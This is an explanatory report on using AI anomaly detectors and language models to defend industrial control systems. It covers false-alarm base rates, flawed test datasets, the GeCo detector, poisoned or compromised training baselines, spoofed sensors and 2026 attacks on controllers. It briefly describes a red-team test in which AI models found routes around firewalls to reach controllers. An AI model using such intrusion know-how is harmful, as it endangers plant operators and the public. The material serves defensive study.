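A plant has to know what equipment it has before it can fix security problems. Riley told reporters that this is the largest challenge in industrial systems. He said engineers can explain how a safety system works, but not how many devices are connected to the network behind it. Once a plant has tools that can safely listen to the network, he said, "it just becomes a data challenge. It's not an AI challenge." But he also said that organisations that don't use AI to speed up detection and response are falling behind attackers.

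Large institutions struggle with this step too. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports a US Government Accountability Office finding that, two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met requirements to list their networked OT and similar devices. An AI detector can help build a list from network traffic, but it will miss equipment whose traffic it never receives.

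The next step is segmentation, dividing a network into parts and restricting communication between them. The international standards series ISA/IEC 62443 calls the parts zones and the controlled connections between them conduits. In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, an article in the trade magazine Food Engineering, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), says that plants which follow the standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". The network blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless someone has explicitly allowed it. ISA develops the standards and sells training in them, so it gains when plants adopt them.

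At the water tank, engineers could put the controller and the valve in one zone and the historian in another. The conduit between the zones would let the historian read the tank level but not send commands. If an intruder took over the historian and sent the valve a command to open, a firewall would drop it every time, whether it came from a person, malware or an AI agent. An auditor could check the firewall by reading its list of permitted connections and trying a forbidden one, but nobody can work out which attacks a neural network will miss by reading its weights.

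Reynolds was discussing AI inside control software, and his argument applies only partly to AI used for defence. A security monitor needs data from the zones it protects. If it runs in a vendor's cloud, the plant has to open a conduit to the outside, which adds the kind of connection that segmentation is meant to limit. Segmentation also can't verify that a permitted reading is true, so a falsified tank level would reach the historian like any other value.

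Rehearsal is another inexpensive measure. A plant that can run by hand can survive an attack that every detector missed, but in the SANS survey of practitioners, only 15% said they could safely run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. Among organisations whose recovery plans included industrial systems and were tested at least once a year, 46% expected to restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Those are their own estimates, and well-run organisations may simply be more likely to hold tests.

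### Specialists who advise caution

Some specialists doubt that plants are ready for AI. Sam Maesschalck, an OT engineer at the training company Immersive Labs, argues in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA* that adding AI to industrial systems will fail if plants don't first deal with existing problems. Some devices can't supply as much data as an AI platform needs. Plants without an inventory will also find it harder to predict how the AI will interact with other equipment.

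Rob Demain, chief executive of the British security provider e2e-assure, goes further in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, saying that companies are far from able to secure AI in ordinary IT, "let alone OT". He worries about drift, about models that apply what they learned to situations where it doesn't hold, and about staff who let an AI recommendation override a manual check. His examples concern unsafe control actions, so they are a much weaker argument against a detector that only monitors.

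Dragos' chief executive, Robert Lee, wrote in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, an essay published after the 2026 Davos meeting, that industry was racing towards AI without fully addressing the risks to the systems people depend on. Dragos launched EmberAI a few months later. A company can consistently worry about AI in control systems and sell AI to analysts, but Dragos has something to gain from both the warning and the product.

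None of these three calls for a ban on AI in industrial security. They disagree with the advocates of speed mostly about the order of steps and what a plant has to prove first. US government advice is similar. NSA's summary of the joint guidance from December 2025 tells operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes how the agency also responded to attackers' use of AI in 2026 with advice on zero trust, an approach that assumes intruders may already be inside and keeps verifying users, devices and communications.

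### Where simpler measures fall short

Basic security measures are often hard to carry out. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called OTCC's recommendations great advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. He told The IT Nerd that operators can't easily replace many old systems and can't isolate some of them without serious operational problems. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 42% of respondents said their biggest cybersecurity risk was equipment they can't patch. For some of these machines, passive monitoring may be the only protection a plant can add soon.

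Attackers can also use connections that a plant has to permit. In Booz Allen's test, firewalls and segmentation slowed the AI models, but the models often found another route. One found a gateway with live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. An intruder who controls such a gateway can send commands along approved paths, and a rule that checks only the sender would accept them. An anomaly detector would have an advantage over such a rule if it could flag the commands as unusual.

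Some threats enter a plant on trusted equipment. In SANS's survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named removable media such as USB drives and engineers' laptops as a way in, up from 15%. The share naming supply-chain compromise rose from 21% to 30%. A plant can scan a laptop before it enters, but network segmentation won't stop malware that a contractor carries past it on a device.

OTCC supports both faster adoption of AI and simpler measures. A month before its report on AI, it asked CISA to require federal agencies to make inventories, segment their networks and control remote access. It may make sense for a large company to do both, but a small utility may have to choose, and the record of exposed devices and default passwords is a strong reason to fix those first.

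### Four questions that divide the views

People on all sides could accept a plant with a complete asset inventory, good network segmentation and a passive AI detector. They would still disagree, largely over facts, about whether the detector is worth its cost and whether the plant should let AI do more.

The case for faster adoption depends partly on whether AI can detect attacks that fixed rules miss, such as an unusual command from an approved gateway, without overwhelming a small staff with false alarms. If simple rules do as well in tests, the shortage of skilled people becomes a reason to prefer the rules.

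The views also differ on whether plants have reliable data for a model. Maesschalck doubts that some devices can supply enough of it, while those who want faster adoption think plants already collect more data than they use. People with the qualified view would accept AI where someone can check its data against another source.

The possibility of manipulation adds little risk if an attacker needs so much access to fool an AI tool that they could already do worse damage directly, but it adds much more if a simple trick, such as a misleading device name, can hide an intrusion from the people who depend on the tool.

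The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI should respond to attacks by itself. An analyst may be too slow to stop a 16-minute attack, so advocates of faster adoption have a reason to let AI act without waiting for one. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate argues against automatic responses in OT, because they could interrupt a process such as a military base's supply of clean water. His objection applies to fixed scripts as well as to AI. Whether a plant can safely automate a response depends on what happens if the response is wrong.

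## How well AI detects attacks and how often it is wrong

In published tests, detectors often catch most attacks and raise few false alarms. But attacks are much rarer in a real plant than in test data, and this alone can make nearly every alarm false, even from a good detector. Scores also depend heavily on which data researchers use and how they count alarms.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

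Suppose a detector judges a plant once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and an attacker is active for ten of those minutes. With 90% recall, the detector flags nine of the ten. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 526 normal minutes, so its precision is:

9 / (9 + 526) ≈ 1.7%

About 98 of every 100 alarms would be false, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of normal minutes correctly. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 53 false alarms and raise precision, the share of alarms that are real, to about 15%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in roughly 58,000 normal minutes. Detecting all ten attack minutes would raise precision only from 1.7% to 1.9%.

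A plant might still find such a detector useful. The 526 false alarms come to about ten a week, and the 53 to about one. If each took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 263 hours a year at the higher rate and 26 at the lower one. A small utility with one technician might manage only the lower rate. These figures assume that the detector makes one judgement a minute for the whole plant. A product that judged 50 sensors separately, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, could raise about 2,600 false alarms a year.

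Many products group neighbouring flagged minutes into one alarm. The nine attack minutes would then probably become one alarm. If the false positives came in runs of ten minutes, they would become about 53 alarms, and one alarm in 54 would be real. If they were all isolated, there would still be 526 false alarms, and only one alarm in 527 would be real. Grouping gives staff a shorter list, but it can lower precision because it also reduces the number of true alarms.

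This problem is hard to see in test data because they contain so many attacks. According to *DKD-KAN* (2026), the attack file in the most commonly used SWaT dataset has about 450,000 one-second records, 12.14% of which are from attacks. On that file, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 99%, compared with 1.7% in the year-long example.

*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.983 for a small neural network on SWaT data. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. The network missed 108 of 13,495 anomalous sequences and wrongly flagged 342 of 16,496 normal ones, a false-positive rate of about 2.1%. If it judged a plant once a minute at that rate, it would raise about 10,900 false alarms a year, or 30 a day. *Ti-iLSTM* treats missed anomalies as more serious than false alarms, which is reasonable for a water plant, but staff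 who get 30 false alarms a day may not look closely at a real one.

### Where the test data come from

Plant owners rarely share their data, so researchers rely on public datasets. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) identified 83 of these datasets from 18 earlier studies. Only 15.7% came from real operations. Most of the others came from testbeds, simulations or similar sources, where researchers can stage attacks safely and know exactly when each one began.

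Most attacks in these datasets also come from the final stage, when an intruder is already disrupting the process. Only 8.4% of the datasets follow an attack from the office network into the control system. A good score on the others is weak evidence that a detector would notice an intruder days earlier, when the plant would have more time to respond. The researchers also found no reported streaming evaluations, in which a detector judges data in order as they arrive. Fewer than half of the studies they audited described a disciplined separation of training data from test data.

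Even the popular datasets contain quite different attacks. *Between Zeros and Ones*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues), compares SWaT with WADI, which records a water distribution testbed, and HAI, which covers an industrial testbed with a power-generation element. It measures steady drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition and rapid switching in one-minute windows of SWaT data and in windows with the same number of samples from the other two datasets. Repetition dominated the attacks in WADI, while HAI had more sustained drift and oscillation. Attacks in SWaT often involved frozen readings.

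A detector that is good at finding frozen readings might therefore do well on SWaT and badly on HAI. A simple classifier that the researchers also tested on SWaT had an average F1 of 85.44% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 37.84% when it had to identify the type of behaviour. Identifying the type is harder, so the drop doesn't mean that the classifier missed most attacks. But an operator relying on it could know that something was wrong without knowing whether to shut a valve at once or recalibrate a sensor later.

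Normal operation varies between plants as well. In the dataset from power-grid networks that *Sherlock* (2025) introduces, ordinary switching changed the readings drastically for long periods. The Aachen team that studied labelling methods also simulated a change from wired to wireless communication. Help Net Security reports that the standard deviation of the intervals between messages was under half a millisecond on the wired links, but exceeded 1.4 milliseconds on several links when the wireless channel was disturbed. Detectors that expect regular timing could mistake this interference for an attack, even though the process hadn't changed.

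### Recordings and alarm counts

Many datasets have one recording of normal operation and another with attacks. The two may differ in ways unrelated to the attacks, such as the plant's operating state or the amount of network traffic. A detector can then score well by recognising which recording a sample came from.

In *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested intrusion detection on ProvICS, a dataset from a testbed that runs a simulated chemical reactor. One recording covers about 52 hours of normal operation, and another covers about 21 hours and includes 32 attack actions. They used simple anomaly detectors on four kinds of data: activity on the supervisory computers, activity on the controllers, Modbus messages, and physical measurements.

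They first compared the normal recording with the part of the attack recording before the first labelled attack. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random sample from one group a higher anomaly score than a random sample from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that used computer, controller or network data had AUCs between 0.944 and 0.998, although no labelled attack had happened yet. The detector that used physical measurements had an AUC of about 0.77.

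Next, the researchers compared samples taken during attacks with normal samples from the same recording. For every kind of data, AUC was between 0.149 and 0.535 lower than in the usual comparison, which takes normal samples from a separate recording. Modbus data had given the best results in the usual comparison, but physical measurements did best in this one. On this dataset, a buyer relying on the usual comparison would have chosen the wrong kind of data.

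The same-recording test may be too hard. An attack can affect a plant after its label ends, so some samples labeled normal may still contain its effects. Excluding up to 15 minutes around each attack made little difference, but the effects could last longer than that. The researchers found much smaller differences on HAI, and in some comparisons the result depended on which normal recording they chose. The problem may therefore be serious in some datasets and minor in others.

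ProvICS also shows how much recall depends on the rule for counting detections. The researchers combined all four kinds of data in one detector and set its threshold so that 1.4% of the normal samples used for calibration would exceed it. In the attack recording, the detector was in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside the labelled attack actions. Recall was 96.3% when the researchers counted an attack as detected if any alarm overlapped it, but fell to 12.3% when they allowed each alarm to count for only one attack.

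The detector averaged only 1.3 alarms per test, and the longest lasted 3.8 hours. An operator could not use an alarm that long to tell when the attacker did something new. Still, one long alarm could be appropriate during a sustained intrusion, and Ozbek and colleagues don't propose their stricter rule as a universal standard. The 1.4% setting was a poor guide to the alarm rate in the second recording, so a plant would need to measure false positives on its own data before relying on a calculation like the one above.

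### Attacks the detector has not learned

The main reason to prefer anomaly detection to a list of known attacks is that it might catch new ones. Many published tests don't measure this because researchers train the detector on examples of the same attacks they later use to test it.

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested three published detectors on categories of attack left out of their training. The detectors learn from both normal and attack traffic. The dataset comes from a small gas pipeline system with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. It contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of which belong to attacks of 35 types in seven categories. The researchers trained each detector repeatedly, leaving out a different category each time, and measured how much of that category it caught.

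One detector was a random forest, which combines the decisions of many decision trees. It detected 97.8% of malicious parameter commands, including false setpoints, when it had been trained on examples of them and 2.2% when it hadn't. In the same comparison, a neural network's detection rate for malicious commands to change the state of equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, changed very little, so a buyer who checked only precision would not have noticed the problem.

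The detectors did better when a new attack resembled one in their training data. The random forest and the neural network still caught nearly all attacks that used unusual Modbus function codes, the numbers that tell a device what to do. Other attacks in the training data had also used codes that never appeared in normal traffic. A firewall with a list of permitted codes could also block messages with unusual codes, without machine learning.

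Attacks within the normal range were harder to detect. The dataset includes three attacks that send random false pressure readings. Two of them send impossible values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors could usually recognise these without having been trained on that attack. The third mostly sends plausible values, such as 7.52, and recall dropped sharply for all three detectors when they had not been trained on it. An ordinary alarm limit would also catch the impossible values, so in this case the detectors were weakest on the attack for which a plant would most need something better than a simple rule.

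Kus and colleagues tested only three detectors on one dataset. They wanted to test more, but could not get the code for four recent papers or reproduce the results. Their experiment doesn't cover detectors that learn only from normal operation, which can't memorise attack examples because they aren't trained on any. In other studies, those detectors have generally caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms.

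Later work by Ozbek and colleagues supports part of the concern. They trained three other types of classifier on earlier attack campaigns and tested them on later ones. For computer, controller and network data, AUC again fell when the normal samples came from the same recording as the attacks. This shows that the recording problem also affects classifiers that learn from attacks, although the test differed from the 2022 experiment in that the later campaigns could include familiar techniques.

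### GeCo and readable models of normal behaviour

Several researchers who worked on the 2022 study later developed GeCo, a detector that needs no attack examples. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how GeCo learns an equation for each sensor and actuator from records of normal operation. Engineers can read the equations and check whether they make physical sense.

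To find an equation, GeCo tries many combinations of up to three other values from the plant. It fits each combination to past data and keeps the one with the smallest average squared error. For the level sensor LIT101 in SWaT's first tank, it found:

next level = 1.0 × current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

The equation behaves roughly as an engineer would expect, with the water level staying almost constant when no water moves, rising with inflow and falling with outflow. If the inflow meter reads 2.5 and nothing flows out, the equation predicts a rise of 0.489 millimetres over the next second.

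During operation, GeCo compares each prediction with the next reading. One small error may just be noise, so it adds errors up over time with a method called CUSUM:

new total = max(0, old total + |reading − prediction| − allowance)

The allowance is the average error on normal data plus one standard deviation. In normal operation, the total usually stays near zero. GeCo raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold based on the highest total in the training data.

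In an invented example, an attacker makes the reported level rise by 1 millimetre a second while the equation predicts 0.489. The error is 0.511 each second, which on its own might be mistaken for ripples on the water. After subtracting an allowance of 0.2 from each error, the total grows by 0.311 a second and passes the threshold of 9 after 29 seconds.

The researchers tested GeCo on the SWaT, WADI, HAI and BATADAL datasets. BATADAL covers a town's water network, with one reading an hour. They compared GeCo with five other detectors that learn from normal data. SIMPLE combines four basic checks, such as whether a reading is outside its usual range. Seq2SeqNN is a neural network that predicts the next readings. Invariant looks for rules that always hold in normal data. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, gives the example that the water level must be below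 its maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. TABOR models the order and timing of the plant's states, and PASAD looks for departures from the usual pattern of a signal.

The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught, followed by its number of false alarms. Each continuous alarm counts once, and the team ignored false alarms within a minute of an attack.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
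| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeCo | 86%, 4 | 79%, 0 | 90%, 8 | 100%, 0 |
| SIMPLE | 75%, 18 | 64%, 8 | 88%, 4 | 71%, 4 |
| Invariant | 86%, 182 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 12 | 100%, 865 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
| TABOR | 56%, 27 | 57%, 3 | 46%, 4 | 14%, 2 |
| PASAD | 44%, 14 | 36%, 3 | 16%, 51 | 79%, 32 |

GeCo caught at least as many attacks as any other detector on all four datasets, usually with few false alarms. SIMPLE caught at least as many as the neural network on each dataset, so the more complex model had no clear advantage. This supports the case for trying simple checks first in plants, although GeCo's results also show that a program can learn something more useful than the basic checks and still be readable.

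The same detectors can compare differently under other measures. When the researchers counted individual records on SWaT, Invariant's precision was 97.3% and GeCo's was 94.8%. But Invariant raised 182 separate false alarms, while GeCo raised four. Staff respond to alarms, so they would probably prefer GeCo. Seq2SeqNN flagged only 10.9% of SWaT's attack records but caught 75% of the attacks at some point. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that detector rankings can change considerably with the measure, the settings and the test procedure, and that no type of detector is best everywhere.

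GeCo also did well against rules written by people. Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 published rules for SWaT, such as one requiring a flow reading above a certain level when the inlet valve is open. They removed 14 duplicates and 16 rules that caused many false alarms. The remaining 33 caught 53% of the attacks with three false alarms, compared with GeCo's 86% and four. A team of engineers who set out to protect the whole plant might have written a more complete set, but that is difficult. Wolsing and colleagues mention that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board failed to produce a full model of SWaT after months of trying.

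GeCo may perform worse in a real plant. The researchers ran all the tests themselves and chose two of its settings separately for each dataset. Its performance changed little over a wide range of settings on BATADAL, but it needed different settings on HAI. GeCo raised four false alarms in SWaT's roughly five-day attack file, and at that rate it would raise about 280 a year.

The team tried GeCo with its default settings on a simulated chemical process that it hadn't used before. GeCo caught all five attacks with no false alarms, but the test lasted only 6.7 hours. A detector that raised ten false alarms a day at random would have about a 6% chance of raising none in that time.

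GeCo would be difficult to train for large plants because it tries so many combinations of values. Training took about 15 hours for SWaT's 48 values and almost 47 days for WADI's 122, on a server that could run 128 tasks at once. A plant with 1,000 values would have about 4,500 times as many combinations as WADI, so training would take centuries at the same speed. Engineers could limit the search to equipment that is close together, but they would need some of the expert knowledge that GeCo is meant to replace, and might exclude a connection they didn't know about. Once trained, GeCo usually checks a set of readings in less than two milliseconds.

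Moving any detector to another plant takes more work. The dissertation *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* points out that industrial systems are rarely identical, while much of the research focuses on particular protocols or industries. GeCo can use the same method in every plant, but it has to learn new equations for each one.

### Whether explanations name the right component

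Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes work at the University of Bristol by Kornkamon Mathuros, Sarad Venugopalan and Sridhar Adepu. They ran two detectors on SWaT data, a statistical method called ECOD and a neural network called DeepSVDD. ECOD caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. Each detector caught some attacks that the other missed, and together they flagged 40 of 41 attacks. A plant that used both would also have to deal with the false alarms from each.

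The Bristol researchers then added four methods for explaining the alarms. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, are attribution methods like those that Fung and colleagues tested with mixed results. The article gives no figure for how often the explanations identified the component under attack. A sensor can contribute strongly to an alarm because an attacker changed it or because it is reacting correctly to a change elsewhere. If someone forces a valve open, for example, the level sensor may look more unusual than the valve.

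GeCo locates attacks more simply. Each of its equations covers one sensor or actuator, so an alarm shows which value departed from its prediction. In one SWaT attack, someone set the pressure reading from sensor DPIT301 too high. GeCo raised alarms for that sensor and for the water level in the next tank. An operator could compare the predictions with the readings and see that the pressure sensor was the likely target.

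Wolsing and colleagues measured this more generally by mapping which values depend on which others. On average, the alarms were half a step on this map from the value under attack, and they were often on the value itself. The calculation left out values unconnected to the rest of the map, so it may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

The team also showed GeCo's alarms to six people with experience of industrial systems. Each examined three real attacks and one false alarm on SWaT's first tank. They misinterpreted the alarm for a real attack in only one of 18 cases. Three recognised the false alarm, and two others said they could not find an attack. The results are encouraging, but the researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts and chose the tank because it was easy to understand. People may do much worse when there are hundreds of connected machines and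 the alarm comes in the middle of the night.

### Language models and industrial alerts

In *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), one language model summarises the normal relationships between sensors and actuators, and another compares new readings with them. For an attack on SWaT's first tank, the system's explanation listed the inlet valve MV101 as involved, which matched the attack log. This one correct example can't be used to estimate how often the system is right.

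*Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) reports how accurately a language model matched evidence from SWaT to techniques in ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of how attackers operate in industrial systems. In the main test, the model made seven correct matches, missed three and made 119 false ones, for a precision of about 5.6%. When the researchers gave it information about how parts of the plant depend on each other, it made the same seven correct matches but only 66 false ones. This raised precision to about 9.6%, but an analyst would still have to reject nine or ten suggestions for every correct one.

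The extra information did not bring the same improvement on WADI or BATADAL. The researchers counted errors against the dataset's labels, so some of the false matches might describe real activity that the labels omit.

The model's answers also changed when the researchers ran it again with the same evidence and instructions. Over three runs, average recall was 63.3% both with and without the extra information about the plant, compared with 70% in the first run. The model correctly identified different techniques in different runs. The extra information reduced false matches every time but didn't consistently improve recall. Three runs are too few to estimate how much the answers would vary in regular use, but they show that an analyst could get a different diagnosis by asking twice.

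Tighter limits on the language model seem to reduce false alarms. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a system that calls a language model only after simpler checks find something suspicious. The model has to answer in a fixed format, and a filter removes physically impossible explanations. In a run of 1,400 steps, neither of the two models tested raised a false alarm outside the four attack periods. A standard anomaly detector wrongly flagged 273 normal windows, or about 19.5%. The checks and the filter probably explain much of the difference, and four attacks are a small test.

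*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) uses a language model only to interpret signals from a simulated copy of the plant. The language model depended on the detector's output, and the detector was less precise and raised more false alarms on the BATADAL dataset, where the attacks were less distinct. A clear explanation could make a false alarm more convincing.

A language model performed poorly as the detector itself in the Aachen team's test. According to Help Net Security, running one on all of SWaT's process data required more than the 96 gigabytes of memory on the team's machine. When they divided the plant into smaller parts, the model raised alerts almost constantly, though somewhat less so in one part where the readings varied little. They also couldn't tell why it raised any particular alert.

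There is less evidence on how well assistants answer questions about industrial protocols and controllers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) describes SECURE, an earlier set of tests that emphasized industrial systems. It covered tasks such as interpreting vulnerabilities and writing security advice, and the seven models tested, including GPT-4, differed widely in performance. Those models are now old, so the differences are little help to a plant choosing a current assistant.

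*CritBench* (2026) tests AI models on tasks based on digital electrical substations. A model has to read configuration files, understand the substation's protocols and interact with live machines. Earlier security tests had mostly covered ordinary IT systems, such as websites and Linux computers. *CritBench* comes closer to testing what an industrial assistant needs to know, but many of its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, and a model could be good at those and still misread an alarm caused by maintenance.

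The way researchers score answers can hide errors too. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of assistants for general security teams, describes a method that generates five questions from an assistant's answer and measures how similar they are to the user's question. This can check whether the answer is on topic. But if an engineer asks which command closes a valve and the assistant gives the command that opens it, the answer could still score well.

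None of these evaluations measured how often an assistant is wrong in a live plant. A plant could estimate this by giving an assistant old alerts whose causes engineers have established, including false alarms and alerts caused by routine maintenance. Running each alert several times would also show how often the diagnosis changes on the same evidence.

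## Whether the data can be trusted

Unlike researchers testing a detector, a plant that trains one on its own records usually doesn't know which records come from attacks. It has to assume that its readings are accurate and that it was running normally when it recorded them. Either assumption can be wrong by accident or because someone has interfered. Accidental errors often leave signs, such as a frozen or impossible value, but an attacker can choose false values that look right.

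### Faulty sensors and missing readings

Accidental errors can go unnoticed because a wrong reading may look ordinary. Applied Control Solutions, the consultancy of control engineer Joe Weiss, describes a facility whose staff suspected that its sensors and displays did not reflect what the plant was producing. They weren't worried about an attack. The investigators used machine learning to analyse the raw electrical signals from 16 sensors on one production line. They found sensors that didn't work and pump problems that the operators' displays had not shown, and estimated the loss at 3% of net product.

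A detector trained on that line's stored readings would have learned the broken sensors' values as normal. The case shows that staff can run a line without knowing which parts of their data are wrong. Because it is a single case that a consultancy chose to publicise, it can't be used to estimate how many plants have similar faults.

A badly calibrated sensor can be even harder to notice if a controller depends on it. Suppose a controller holds a tank at 50 cm and the level sensor starts to read 2 cm too high. The controller lets the water fall to 48 cm, where the sensor reads 50 cm again. The display, the historian and the detector all receive a steady 50 cm, so none of them shows anything unusual.

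Some quantities aren't measured. If a tank has no meter on its outlet, a falling level could mean high demand, a leak or an open drain, and a model can't distinguish between these from the level alone. The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC warns that good, consistent sensor data are hard to collect across scattered sites, and that datasets may not capture rare situations that matter for safety. Gathering the data in one place also creates a risk, because an attacker who steals them can plan a more precise attack.

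During maintenance, technicians connect laptops, change programs and move valves by hand. If the baseline recording includes this work, the detector may learn that a laptop reprogramming a controller is normal, but leaving the work out may cause alarms at every later maintenance visit.

Even a good baseline goes out of date. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite an earlier comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The plant's behaviour had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until the researchers retrained it. They also mention a model of an industrial boiler that needed retraining because the way the boiler was fed kept varying. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep updating their models with new plant data.

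### Baselines recorded during an intrusion

An intruder may already be inside the network when a plant records its baseline. Help Net Security reports that organisations in the SANS survey of practitioners caught only 41% of incidents within 24 hours. *DAICS*, the detector for SWaT, needed seven days of normal data. If an intrusion went unnoticed for 30 days, a seven-day recording made at a random time in the same year would have about a 10% chance of overlapping with it.

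If an intruder is already in the network when a detector's training data is recorded, the detector may learn the intruder's activity as normal. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI, CISA and partner agencies issued in April and updated in July, describes intruders putting remote-access software on victims' modems. A network detector that started learning after that might treat the remote connection as ordinary traffic. It would be more likely to flag the connection if the intruder stayed inactive during the recording and connected later.

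Process baselines have the same problem. According to the advisory, a related group began a campaign in November 2023 that compromised at least 75 devices and replaced valid controller programs with malicious ones. The agencies still observe that code. If a plant trained a process detector while its controller was running the malicious code, the model would learn how the plant behaves under the attacker's program.

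The agencies give similar advice about controllers, some of which have a physical switch that blocks remote changes while the program runs. They advise operators to check the program before turning the switch, because turning it locks in any malicious code already there. A plant could likewise check its controllers' programs and its list of connected devices before recording a baseline.

### Readings with no proof of origin

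Many industrial sensors report a value by varying an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. For a level sensor, 4 might mean an empty tank and 20 a full one, so the controller would read 12 as half full. The current carries no information about which device produced it, so someone who connects another device to the cable can send the same 12 milliamps.

Kravchik and colleagues describe several other ways to falsify sensor data. An attacker could replace or reprogram a sensor, influence it from outside, or send false data over a wireless link. In a large water system, the sensors may be easier to reach than the controller, because they may be spread over a wide area while the controller sits in a guarded building.

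To prove where a reading came from, a sensor would typically need to store a secret key and use it in a calculation for each message. Control's *It is not possible to meet Senate cyber disclosure requirements* points out that many sensors are simple devices with too little computing power for many security technologies. Weiss quotes a NIST report acknowledging that even modern sensors and actuators may lack many security capabilities.

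Network monitors also don't receive some of the evidence that might expose a false reading. According to Control's *Critical infrastructures cannot be secured when process sensors are not secure*, before equipment turns a sensor's signal into a network message, it filters out the data that could validate the sensor. The monitor might receive only "50 cm", without the small fluctuations in the current that could reveal a failing or substituted sensor.

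Weiss argues that any monitoring that relies on such sensors has the same weakness. In *Changing the Paradigm of Control System Cyber Security*, Weiss and Samoiloff (2019) say that network anomaly detectors treat sensor input as secure and authenticated, although the sensors have no authentication. In Energy Central's *The Unaddressed Cyber Frontier*, Weiss writes that upstream security will always be "one exploitable layer too late" until someone independently validates the raw signals. Weiss has a commercial interest in this argument, as does Samoiloff, who was chief executive of a company that sells sensor monitoring.

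Other specialists think Weiss exaggerates the problem. Control's *Sensors and Sensibility* quotes a critic from Dragos who says Weiss has mischaracterised it, and who compares his position to the theory that people can't know anything unless they are certain of what their senses tell them. According to Energy Central's *IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring*, industrial security consultant Dale Peterson also disputed how much the missing authentication matters and said he didn't know whether sensor accuracy was important.

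Test results support the critics up to a point. At least seven attacks in the SWaT dataset falsify tank levels, and GeCo, the detector that learns readable equations, caught 86% of all attacks in that dataset. It did not need authenticated sensors, because a false level usually disagrees with the flow readings. Weiss's argument is much stronger where a tank has only one useful measurement, or where an attacker controls enough sensors to keep the false values consistent.

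It is also hard to tell from Weiss's work how often attackers falsify sensors. Weiss (2026), in *Sensors Converge presentation on process sensor cybersecurity considerations*, says that sensor incidents have caused catastrophic and fatal events that nobody identified as cyber-related. But he counts both malicious and unintentional incidents. IEEE ComSoc's *Key Differences Between Network Cybersecurity and Control System Cybersecurity* (2026) shows that his definition includes electronic and automation failures in sensor signals and firmware. Counting both is reasonable for assessing threats to safety, since a false pressure reading can cause an explosion whether it comes from an attack or a fault.

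In comments to the US Energy Department, Weiss (2021) proposed monitoring sensors' electrical signals in real time, on equipment with no internet connection. Engineers had long used this approach to check the health of equipment, he wrote, but using it for security required machine learning that had only recently become available.

### The 2026 attacks on controllers and displays

The intruders in this year's US cases changed data after it had left the sensors. According to the FBI, CISA and partner agencies, they copied the project files, which hold each exposed controller's program and settings. They then changed or deleted parts of the programs and altered the data on operators' displays. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

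The changes also disabled critical alarms and shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to operators. At one US site, the intruders loaded a file that kept the instructions needed further down the process but overrode those that kept the plant within safe limits. Much of the plant may therefore have seemed to be working normally.

In the cases the agencies describe, the intruders did not target an AI model. If they changed only the display, a detector that read from the controller would still have received the true values, and an engineer might have noticed that those values didn't match the display. If the altered program produced the false values, the historian and the detector would have received them too.

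A network detector might have had a better chance because it could flag the new program as it arrived. The agencies advise plants to watch for messages that modify a controller's program or change its operating mode. A fixed rule can also detect such messages. Weiss complains that official advisories leave out insecure sensors, but these intruders did not need to attack sensors because they could reach the controllers directly.

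Attackers can also corrupt calculated data. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage tool with core components from 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations. One of its triggers was a simulated material density above 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium or weapons-grade plutonium can reach when compressed for a nuclear explosion. Engineers received distorted results with no sign of a fault. The tool did not involve AI, but similar tampering could corrupt a digital twin or the simulated data that some researchers use to train detectors.

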